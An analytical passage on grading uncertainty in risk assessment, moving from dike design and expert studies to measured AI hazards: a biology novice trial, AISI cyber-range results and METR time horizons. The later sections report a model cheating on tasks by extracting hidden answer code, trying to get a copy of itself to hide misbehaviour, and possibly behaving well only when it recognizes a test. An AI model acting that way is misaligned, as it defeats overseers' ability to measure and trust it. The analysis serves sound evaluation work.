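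An analyst who relied on the scientific assessments of the 1990s would have added almost nothing to her sea-level forecast for Antarctica, and might have called the remaining uncertainty statistical. Today she has scenarios with and without collapsing ice cliffs, and suspects that neither is right. Her forecast has moved from statistical uncertainty to scenario uncertainty and recognized ignorance, while her knowledge of ice cliffs has moved the other way, from total ignorance to scenario uncertainty. One discovery cannot move her in both directions on the same scale unless the scale measures two different things.

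It is more accurate to say that she had misjudged her level of uncertainty in the 1990s, since the physics of the ice did not change when glaciologists began to worry about it. The wording of the 2003 paper also suggests this. It refers to uncertainties that people had previously missed or understated, and in both cases the earlier grade was wrong.

Uncertainty can also increase without any misreading. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an old dike has a core of sand instead of clay, and orders a test that is right 95 per cent of the time for either material. If the test indicates sand, the probability of sand rises to 50 per cent, and she is far less sure than before, even though her first estimate was reasonable. On average such a test makes her surer, because nine times out of ten it indicates clay and the chance of sand drops to about 0.3 per cent. Her uncertainty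 is statistical both before and after the test, so she has moved within a level, whereas the analyst of the 1990s did not know that a question about ice cliffs existed.

The fact that both sides accept shows that analysts cannot judge their level of uncertainty by how sure they feel, and that every grade is provisional, but it does not refute the idea of levels. It also gives the best reason to rate the evidence separately, since Walker and colleagues noted that research can raise the pedigree of a number while increasing the uncertainty about it. Antarctica appears to be such a case, with better theory and more data supporting a much wider range. A minister who saw only the levels would conclude that scientists understand the ice less well than they did thirty years ago.

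## Whether analysts agree on the level

Suppose two analysts study the three dikes with the same evidence. One classes sea-level rise as statistical uncertainty, compares expected costs and recommends the medium dike. The other classes it as scenario uncertainty, minimizes the largest regret and recommends the high dike. If the level of uncertainty has to determine the method, the government's choice of dike depends on which analyst it hired, unless competent analysts usually assign the same level to the same unknown. The evidence on whether they do is limited, and the best of it comes from interviews about genetically modified plants.

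### Twelve experts on modified plants

For *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment* (2004), Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small interviewed seven leading experts in spring 2003 about an oilseed rape that survives the weedkiller glufosinate. Four were scientists at Canada's agriculture department, one worked at a Danish laboratory, and one worked at Bayer and had previously worked for the company that developed the crop. The seventh withheld their affiliation. The concern was that the rape, or its hybrids with wild relatives, would come up in later crops as weeds that glufosinate no longer kills. An American regulator had concluded that the crop would not harm farming.

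In the interviews, which Krayer von Krauss describes in his thesis, the experts checked a diagram of causes and effects, looked for hidden assumptions, rated the data by pedigree and considered possible surprises. Then they placed seven elements of the assessment, and its overall conclusion, on a line from 0 (perfect knowledge) to 1 (total ignorance). Statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognized ignorance each covered a stretch of the line, which the interviewer explained beforehand.

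For most elements, the lowest and highest answers were far apart, but each expert gave fairly similar answers from one element to the next. Some experts stayed near the statistical end throughout, while most stayed around the middle. If a level described what is unknown about an element, experts would probably agree on each element's level and give different elements different levels. The answers seem instead to reflect each expert's temperament. Krayer von Krauss also mentions anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first number one has given.

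The pedigree scores also diverged. One expert gave the data on how well hybrids survive and reproduce a quarter of the maximum total, and another gave it the maximum. Rating the evidence separately, as some critics of the levels prefer, therefore doesn't avoid disagreement.

The experts' average answers were more sensible than their individual ones. On average, they were most uncertain about whether the crop would breed with wild relatives and how its seeds and offspring would fare. One expert said that only small numbers of hybrids occur in practice. That October, a paper in *Science* estimated that crosses with some weedy relatives could produce up to 49,000 hybrid plants a year in the United Kingdom.

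Five of the experts also took a consistency test. Each divided 100 poker chips among the elements to show how much they would pay to remove the uncertainty about each. A consistent expert should put the most chips on elements where the uncertainty is deep, the conclusion is sensitive to it and research could reduce it. Krayer von Krauss combined the first two conditions by taking the square root of an element's level times its sensitivity, and found that the chips followed this measure only loosely. He suspected that some experts had misunderstood the questions or had favored research in their own fields. The measure may also be at fault, since it treats a level of 0.8 as twice a level of 0.4, although the line only sorts uncertainties into classes, and critics dispute even the order of those classes.

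### Defining the levels in words

For a second study, in spring 2005, Krayer von Krauss dropped the line and defined each level in words. Five experts assessed what biologists know about transgene silencing, in which a gene that engineers have inserted into a plant stops working. Krayer von Krauss, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnosing and prioritizing uncertainties according to their relevance for policy*, later published the case. For each component of the mechanism, the experts chose a score:

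- 0: they know exactly what the value will be.
- 1: they know the possible values and their probabilities.
- 2: they know the possible values and can rank them.
- 3: they know the possible values but cannot rank them.
- 4: they can imagine some values but do not know the bounds.
- 5: they cannot imagine the possible values.

A score of 1 meant statistical uncertainty, 2 and 3 meant scenario uncertainty, and 4 and 5 meant ignorance. These definitions resemble the ones that Kwakkel and colleagues published five years later, so the study is also an early trial of grading by what an analyst can do. The thesis gives the individual scores, five of which show the main patterns:

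| Component | Experts' scores | Average | Level assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small RNA molecules | 0, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.4 | Statistical uncertainty |
| Changes to the proteins that package DNA | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.6 | Statistical uncertainty |
| Direct repeats in the DNA | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3 | 2.2 | Scenario uncertainty |
| Interactions between stretches of DNA | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4.5 | 3.7 | Scenario uncertainty |
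| Recognition factors | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.8 | Recognized ignorance |

Averaging the five experts' scores hides much of their disagreement. The average for the small RNA molecules falls at the level of statistical uncertainty, although one expert claimed perfect knowledge of them and another chose a score that means ignorance. Three experts chose an ignorance score for the interactions between stretches of DNA, but the average falls at the scenario level.

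The scores allow a rough calculation of how well the experts agreed. If everything below 2 counts as statistical, two experts picked at random assigned the same level to a component about 54 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because more than half of all the scores fell in the statistical class. Experts who drew their answers blindly from the same pool would agree about 39 per cent of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between several raters, corrects for this:

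κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.54 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.25.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance would produce. With only nine components and five experts, the result could easily have been much higher or lower. One expert also lowers it, with scores that average just over 3, while the other four experts' averages are between 1.4 and 1.8. Even so, this is poor agreement for a grade that is supposed to determine the choice of method.

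The definitions in words did get all five experts to use a wide range of scores, so they were at least distinguishing between components. On the poker-chip test, one chapter of the thesis reports no significant gain in consistency and another reports a slight improvement.

### Disagreement or misunderstanding

Two experts may choose different levels because they judge the science differently or because they read the definitions differently. The expert who gave the small RNA molecules a 4 may have known of awkward results, or may have wanted more evidence before claiming to know "the range of possible values". In their 2006 reply to Norton and colleagues, Krayer von Krauss and colleagues admitted that broad definitions make these two reasons hard to tell apart. They suggested asking experts to justify their answers, which they thought would help somewhat.

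Inexperience is another possible cause. In *Using the W&H integrated uncertainty analysis framework with non-initiated experts*, Krayer von Krauss and Janssen (2005) discuss the method used in the crop interviews (W&H stands for Walker and Harremoës). They report that many of the framework's concepts were unfamiliar, and perhaps somewhat controversial, to experts who give policy advice, and that interviewers must take care not to intimidate or confuse them. In both studies, the people who assigned levels were plant scientists new to the scheme. Krayer von Krauss had always expected advisers to be trained in it, as assessors at the Dutch environmental agency were. A defender of the levels can fairly argue that the scheme shouldn't be judged by how untrained people first used it.

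Krayer von Krauss began by believing that, with good enough definitions, analysts could identify levels beyond the statistical one as uniquely as they can identify statistical uncertainty. By the end he called this belief "rather naive" and thought there would always be several legitimate views of how uncertain something is. He argued that the interviews had still been worthwhile, because vague terms force people to discuss what they mean. The oilseed experts had also raised three concerns outside the official assessment: weeds that resist a second and more widely used weedkiller, contaminated seed, and lost export markets. This is a good defence of the matrix as a way to start a conversation, but it means giving up the idea that an analyst can look up the level and then know which method to use.

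### Attempts to make grading more objective

Analysts can disagree about the level because a broad entry can belong in several places. In the dike matrix, the steepness *a* appeared at three levels, so two analysts who each had to give it a single level could choose differently even if they agreed about the North Sea itself. Jord Warmink, a Dutch water engineer, and his colleagues adapted an existing framework to deal with this kind of problem in *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models* (2010). They wanted to identify uncertainties more objectively and produce an overview that listed each one only once.

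To get such a list for the dike, an analyst would split any entry that fits more than one cell until each part has one location, one level and one nature. "Uncertainty about *a*" would become three entries, one for each of its levels. Splitting also prevents double counting, such as entering the same doubt about the ice under both inputs and model structure.

Warmink and colleagues demonstrated their method in two case studies from water management and concluded that it makes uncertainty analyses of different models easier to compare. The cases show that the method can produce an orderly list, but testing whether it makes the levels objective would require two people to classify the same model independently. Splitting entries can also move the disagreement to an earlier stage, because one analyst may split an entry that another leaves whole.

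Another approach starts from documents instead of opinions. Grieger, Hansen and Baun (2009), in *The known unknowns of nanomaterials*, used this approach to study the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials, whose particles are so small that they may behave differently from the same substance in bulk. They screened 31 reports and articles by leading scientists and authorities. According to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology* (2009), a news article about the study, the researchers found 2,752 mentions of uncertainty or incomplete knowledge, about 89 per document, and ranked the gaps by how often they were mentioned.

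The gaps covered nearly every aspect of the subject. Scientists lacked reliable test procedures and equipment, full descriptions of the materials they were testing, and assessments of exposure and harm. Grieger and colleagues judged that knowledge was at an early stage and expected research to close most of the gaps. They recommended starting with the tests and descriptions because they saw very little natural variability there and so expected research to reduce uncertainty soonest. Laboratories also needed agreed tests to compare their results.

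Anyone can repeat the count, which is an advantage over asking for a number between 0 and 1. But a count shows how often people mention a gap, and 31 documents on one subject may repeat each other. The team still had to judge the level. According to *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental and Health Risks of Nanomaterials* (Grieger, Hansen and Baun, 2008), a conference abstract on the same work, the team first located the uncertainties and then assigned their level and sensitivity itself. It acknowledged that its estimate of the level was debatable, especially because of "unknown unknowns". A single team's grades also can't show whether a second team would have given the same ones.

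Analysts cannot agree on a level if they use different scales, and engineers have created more of them. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) compares frameworks for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by built-in computers, such as cars and power grids. Several frameworks adapt the 2003 scale. One mainly distinguishes statistical from scenario uncertainty. Another runs from certainty to ignorance, with "current information" and "complete information" in between. A third replaces the levels with five orders of ignorance, the last of which is uncertainty about whether the other orders exist. A fourth uses "level" for the part of the system where the uncertainty arises.

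Mäkelburg and colleagues describe a "jungle of terminology". They counted definitions of location, finding nine under five names, but the terms for levels are clearly in a similar state. The same complaint appears in *Where do uncertainties reside within environmental risk assessments* (2016), a study of pesticides in surface water. Walker and colleagues tried to harmonize the vocabulary in 2003, but other analysts have since made variations of their framework too.

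### An experiment on agreement

The crop interviews show that specialists without training often assign different levels to the same unknown, even when the definitions are in words. They leave open whether trained analysts would do better and whether better agreement would change any decision. Researchers could test both at modest cost. The first part of the experiment might go like this:

1. The researchers choose 60 unknowns from several fields, split them so that each concerns one thing, and write a short dossier on each. Every rater sees the same evidence.
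2. They train 20 analysts and assign them at random to two sets of definitions, those of 2003 and those of 2010. The analysts practise on cases that nobody disputes, such as a throw of dice.
3. Each analyst grades every dossier alone and writes down a reason. The reasons help to separate different readings of a definition from different views of the evidence.
4. A month later, the analysts grade 20 of the dossiers again. An analyst who often disagrees with herself can hardly be expected to agree with a colleague.
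5. The researchers calculate kappa for each set of definitions.

The correction for luck matters because analysts may favour one level. Suppose two analysts each put 70 per cent of the dossiers at the scenario level, 20 per cent at the statistical level and 10 per cent at recognized ignorance. They would agree on about 54 per cent of the dossiers by luck, so if they actually agreed on 70 per cent, kappa would be only about 0.35. The researchers could also use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two analysts choose neighbouring levels. The weighting assumes that the levels have an order, so the researchers should report the unweighted figure too.

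The second part of the experiment has to test whether the level affects what people do, because analysts can agree on a level without it being useful. For example, they would agree perfectly about forecasts beyond 2050 if a rule classed all of them as scenario uncertainty, but the rule would not help anyone. Krayer von Krauss proposed a similar test, in which researchers would either give people information about uncertainty in a simulated decision and see what they decide, or follow a real decision in which such information played a part. The nanomaterials work shows why this needs checking. Its grades could guide research funders, but Grieger, Baun and Owen (2009), in *Redefining risk research priorities for nanomaterials*, warned that conventional risk assessment might take decades and that regulators had little support for decisions in the meantime.

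For this part, the researchers would give planners the dossier on the three dikes, randomly assigning each planner a version labelled "statistical uncertainty", one labelled "scenario uncertainty" or one with no label. Each planner would then pick a method and a dike. Since the evidence is the same in all three versions, any systematic difference in their choices would come from the label.

Suppose 80 per cent of planners choose the medium dike under the first label and 40 per cent under the second. Suppose also that two analysts disagree about which label applies 46 per cent of the time, as often as the experts on transgene silencing did. The choice of dike would then depend on who did the grading in at least 18 per cent of cases (0.46 × (0.80 − 0.40)). If planners chose the same dikes under every label, disagreement between analysts would not affect this decision, but the government would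 also have no reason to pay for the grading.

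## AI hazards that have been measured, and how far the numbers reach

Two analysts who grade "misuse of AI in biology" could easily choose different levels. One may be thinking of how much a model helps with laboratory work, which researchers can measure. The other may be thinking of how many people would try to make a dangerous virus, on which there are few data. Warmink and colleagues' remedy for water models, splitting an entry until each part has one level, works here too. A misuse hazard usually splits into four links:

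- Capability: how much the model helps someone do the harmful thing.
- Access: who can get that help despite the developer's safeguards.
- Attempts: how many people try.
- Harm: what follows if they succeed.

The expected harm in a year is roughly the product of the four. If good evidence showed that one of them was close to zero, the product would be small even if the others were poorly known, provided they had some upper limit. Measuring a single link can therefore be worthwhile when the rest are at the scenario level or beyond. For biology, an analyst might grade the links like this:

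| Link | What she has to go on | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A randomized trial with novices in a laboratory | Statistical uncertainty for the models in the trial; scenario uncertainty for later ones |
| Access | Developers' tests of their own safeguards | Statistical uncertainty for the test requests; scenario uncertainty for determined users |
| Attempts | A few past cases, from before such models existed | Scenario uncertainty |
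| Harm | Epidemic models for known diseases | Scenario uncertainty; recognized ignorance for a pathogen unlike any known one |

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a claim may rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but on theoretical arguments when it is very high. In biology, only the first link is supported by much direct measurement.

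### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

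The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with LLMs completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in success or a large increase.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model after the fact. The model estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86 per cent that LLMs help at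 all.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The LLM group did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent in the other group) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

These figures measure only part of the capability link. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether participants could obtain them. The tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified, and participants did not have to combine them into one project. The other three links were fixed by design or absent. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so access was as easy as it could be. The participants were paid to try, and nothing they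 made could be used to estimate how much harm an attack would do.

An analyst also cannot use the trial to argue that the capability link is close to zero. Five people completed the core tasks without any AI, a success rate of 6.6 per cent. If LLMs multiplied that rate by 2.62, the top of the pooled interval, it would reach about 17 per cent.

### Why the result does not carry over to later models

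The pooled interval allows for chance differences between people and between tasks, but not for differences between models, because every participant in the LLM group used models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so even those models changed during the trial. Applying the interval to a model from late 2026 means extrapolating beyond the conditions in which the data were collected, as does extending Wemelsfelder's line to a warmer century.

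To apply the result to later models, an analyst has to assume at least that those models help novices about as much, that novices use them about as skilfully, and that no better tools become available. Each assumption is doubtful. A model that stopped making mistakes in DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles the participants met. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and people may learn to use models better. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer sequence errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

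The weaker assumption that later models help at least as much as those of 2025 is easier to defend. Under it, the trial gives a rough lower limit on their effect, but not the upper limit that somebody deciding whether to release a model would want.

### Ten attacks on a simulated network

Attacks on computer networks are easier to measure, because researchers can run and repeat the whole test on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*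 reported that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten runs, and if it were at the top, three or fewer successes would be equally rare. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent. The two intervals overlap so much that these results alone hardly show that the newer checkpoint is better. Shuffling the nine successes at random among the 20 runs would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer checkpoint also completed a second network, which the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 runs.

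More runs would narrow the intervals, and about 80 would be enough to estimate a rate of 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points. But the estimate would still apply only to this simulated network, which differs from a real one in ways that AISI lists. It has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network.

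The effect of defenders on the attack's success rate could depend heavily on how often they catch the intruder. If they have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the attack escapes notice with probability 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, and a success rate of 60 per cent falls to about 12 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance at each step, it falls only to about 43 per cent. More runs on the undefended network would reduce the sampling error, which is statistical uncertainty, but would not show which figure is closer to the truth. The gap between the simulation and a real network remains scenario uncertainty until somebody tests a defended network.

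### A harder network, and what remained untested

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. For 12 out of 12, the exact 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 74 to 100 per cent.

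Sampling error is therefore a minor concern here. The remaining doubts are about the network, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes them. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond. The testers had switched off one of Windows' built-in security features because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

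*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's network did little to test evasion, the model's weakest skill. Irregular also found that the model's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. This need not contradict the December result, since there is no standard measure of "hardened" and the two organizations used different targets.

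Some of the differences make the test harder than real life. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many networks in use, and AISI thinks that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could improve the results. The models also had no internet access. AISI had sometimes given AI agents internet access in earlier cyber tests, as an attacker would have, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls, introduced after agents acted against real people during a test. These controls are sensible, but they make a test less like a real attack.

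The simulated network may be close enough to the real network of a small company with no security team to justify urgent repairs there, but the 12 successes are much weaker evidence about a bank that watches its systems around the clock.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so its results measure capability rather than access. For access, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in OpenAI's own set of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are not independent. OpenAI watches accounts it considers risky across several conversations, which may stop a persistent user early, but a user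 who finds one trick that works can repeat it. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many determined people get through.

Capability can also change the number of attempts. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Zorz. If a better model doubles the chance of success and its low price triples the number of people who try, the expected number of break-ins rises sixfold. An analyst who updated only the chance of success would expect it to double.

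### Three time horizons for one model

A test result can also depend heavily on the scoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has them attempt software tasks whose difficulty it measures by how long people take to complete them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

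| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Under the standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. Counting them as successes multiplies the estimate by at least 24 and puts it far outside that interval. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" could not tell that the scoring mattered so much. Discarding the cheating attempts, which may seem like a neutral compromise, left no data for several of the long tasks, so the interval under that rule is very wide.

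The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the question. An employer who wants finished software should count cheating as failure. An analyst worried about hacking might not, because finding a flaw in a test environment is rather similar to finding one in a company's network. Neither rule shows what the model would have done if cheating had been impossible. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend for its view that the model could not fully automate AI research.

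AISI has to make a similar choice about how much effort to allow a model. For its cyber time horizons, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, because without the limit the latest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model changed the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check does not measure how far the estimate could move when new models arrive.

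METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The horizon has reached about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that takes the figure from another outlet. Progress is less clear on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do in research.

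### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Test data, like calibration data, have to represent the conditions of use. A storm barrier's gate behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, but an AI model may pick up clues that it is in a test, such as an artificial task or a network with no users. If its behaviour depends on those clues, the test results do not reliably show how it will behave in use.

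Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model recognizing them. If 300 independent tests produce no dangerous action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of such actions. But if the model recognizes 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 carry information about ordinary use, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no bound. Testers usually don't know what share the model recognizes, so they cannot correct for it.

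If a model can recognize tests, some results are less reliable than others. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure to break in is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back. Good behaviour is the weakest evidence, because a model that had learned to behave well only under observation would also behave well in the test.

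In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This does not show that the model behaved better because it recognized a test, and its open cheating suggests that it did not. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was easy to detect, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A fall in observed misbehaviour could therefore mean that models had become safer or that they had become better at hiding it, and the test results alone would not be enough to tell which.

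Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by monitoring how people inside the company use the model. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring with finding the incidents. Outside testers need access to internal systems to do this kind of monitoring. METR also considers it impossible to tell from a traditional pre-release test whether models are merely learning to evade the monitoring.

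### Risk models built from the links

An analyst who has divided a hazard into links can put a number on each link and calculate the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 proposals, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation to AI. In a quantitative version, the analyst would use benchmark scores (results on standard tests) as evidence of capability, ask experts what those scores imply for each link, and combine the answers in a Monte Carlo analysis.

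Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 groups a year want to break into company networks, 10 per cent of them obtain an unrestricted model, 30 per cent of those succeed, and each break-in costs €1 million. The expected loss is €30 million a year. A safeguard that costs €5 million and halves the number of groups that obtain the model pays for itself if the expected loss without it is more than €10 million.

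With AISI's interval for 3 successes in 10 runs, the loss ranges from about €7 million to €65 million, so the safeguard is worth buying over most of the range. But if defenders have a 5 per cent chance of expelling the intruder at each step, the loss falls to about €6 million and the safeguard costs more than it saves. This shows that the next test should include defenders and that repeating the old one would be of little use. Someone judging by intuition would need the same assumptions, but nobody else could check them.

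The benchmark scores are the first weak point. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks may support only a ranking. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score could reflect a very large gain in capability or almost none. If so, an expert would need other evidence to turn a rise from 60 to 80 points into a change in the chance of a successful attack. The biology trial could provide some, but it covers a single generation of models, and one data point is not enough to show how that chance changes as scores rise.

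The writer Ramez Naam raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, partly because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can score. This is a strong objection to using benchmarks to predict success in research. The objection is weaker for network attacks, because an intruder can check at once whether a stolen password works.

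Expert forecasts may be wrong as well. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Chance could explain the internet group's result, since a true rate of 12 per cent would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9 per cent of the time. But the LLM group's four successes among 77 people are hardly compatible with a rate of 27 per cent. A risk model built on those forecasts would have assumed that LLM access multiplied the completion rate by 2.25, a benefit the trial did not find. Cooke's remedy would be to weight experts by their accuracy on such questions, and each new trial supplies a few more on which to test them.

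The calculation also leaves out kinds of misuse that nobody has listed. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating them are still immature.

The number of attempts is the hardest link to estimate. The 1,000 groups in the example was a guess, so the expected loss is partly a guess too, even though the success rate was measured. If the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the expected loss runs from €3 million to €300 million, even if every other link is known exactly. As with the dike on a wider base, the analyst does better to report a threshold. With the other figures as given, the safeguard pays for itself if more than about 330 groups a year would try, and security services may be able to judge whether that many would.

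## AI hazards at the scenario and ignorance levels

Trials and simulated attacks give analysts numbers for at least one step in a misuse hazard. When a hazard depends on AI systems that do not exist yet, analysts may only be able to describe how the harm could happen. AI that speeds up AI research is an example. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments. The results improve the next model, which can then do more of the work. If this loop becomes fast enough, developers could have a new model before anyone has finished testing the safeguards on the old one.

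The work that AI does not speed up limits how fast the loop can become. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the research almost instantly and the other 20 per cent takes as long as before. Research is then five times as fast, or 20 times as fast if AI does 95 per cent. The remaining work might include training runs that take weeks, or judging which results matter. Nobody knows how much of it there will be for future models, or whether each improvement will be harder to find than the last.

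People can describe several futures for AI but have no agreed odds on them, which is scenario uncertainty. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, treats AI progress to 2030 this way. Its scenarios range from a plateau to accelerated progress, according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026). The OECD gives them no probabilities and considers the evidence too weak to rule any out.

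### Forecasts of different events

Many forecasters give numbers anyway. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when artificial general intelligence will exist, defining it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) in 2047. An expert who holds both median views gives it about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

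The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. An AI might do that long before it could outperform every lawyer and accountant, so Clark and the median expert could both be right. Part of the two-decade gap between their forecasts is what Cooke calls shallow uncertainty, which a common definition would remove.

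AI Futures, a forecasting group, follows a trend instead. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so a model with a one-week horizon would need between five and six doublings to reach a year. That would take about two years at their rate, and almost four if the doubling time were eight months. Research might still not be automated by then, because a model that can complete year-long programming tasks might choose poor research questions.

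Researchers can already check some of these forecasts. The institute's median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent. A model has since scored 33 per cent. The forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems, in which case easier questions explain part of the gap. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. By contrast, novices with AI had far less success in the biology trial than forecasters had expected.

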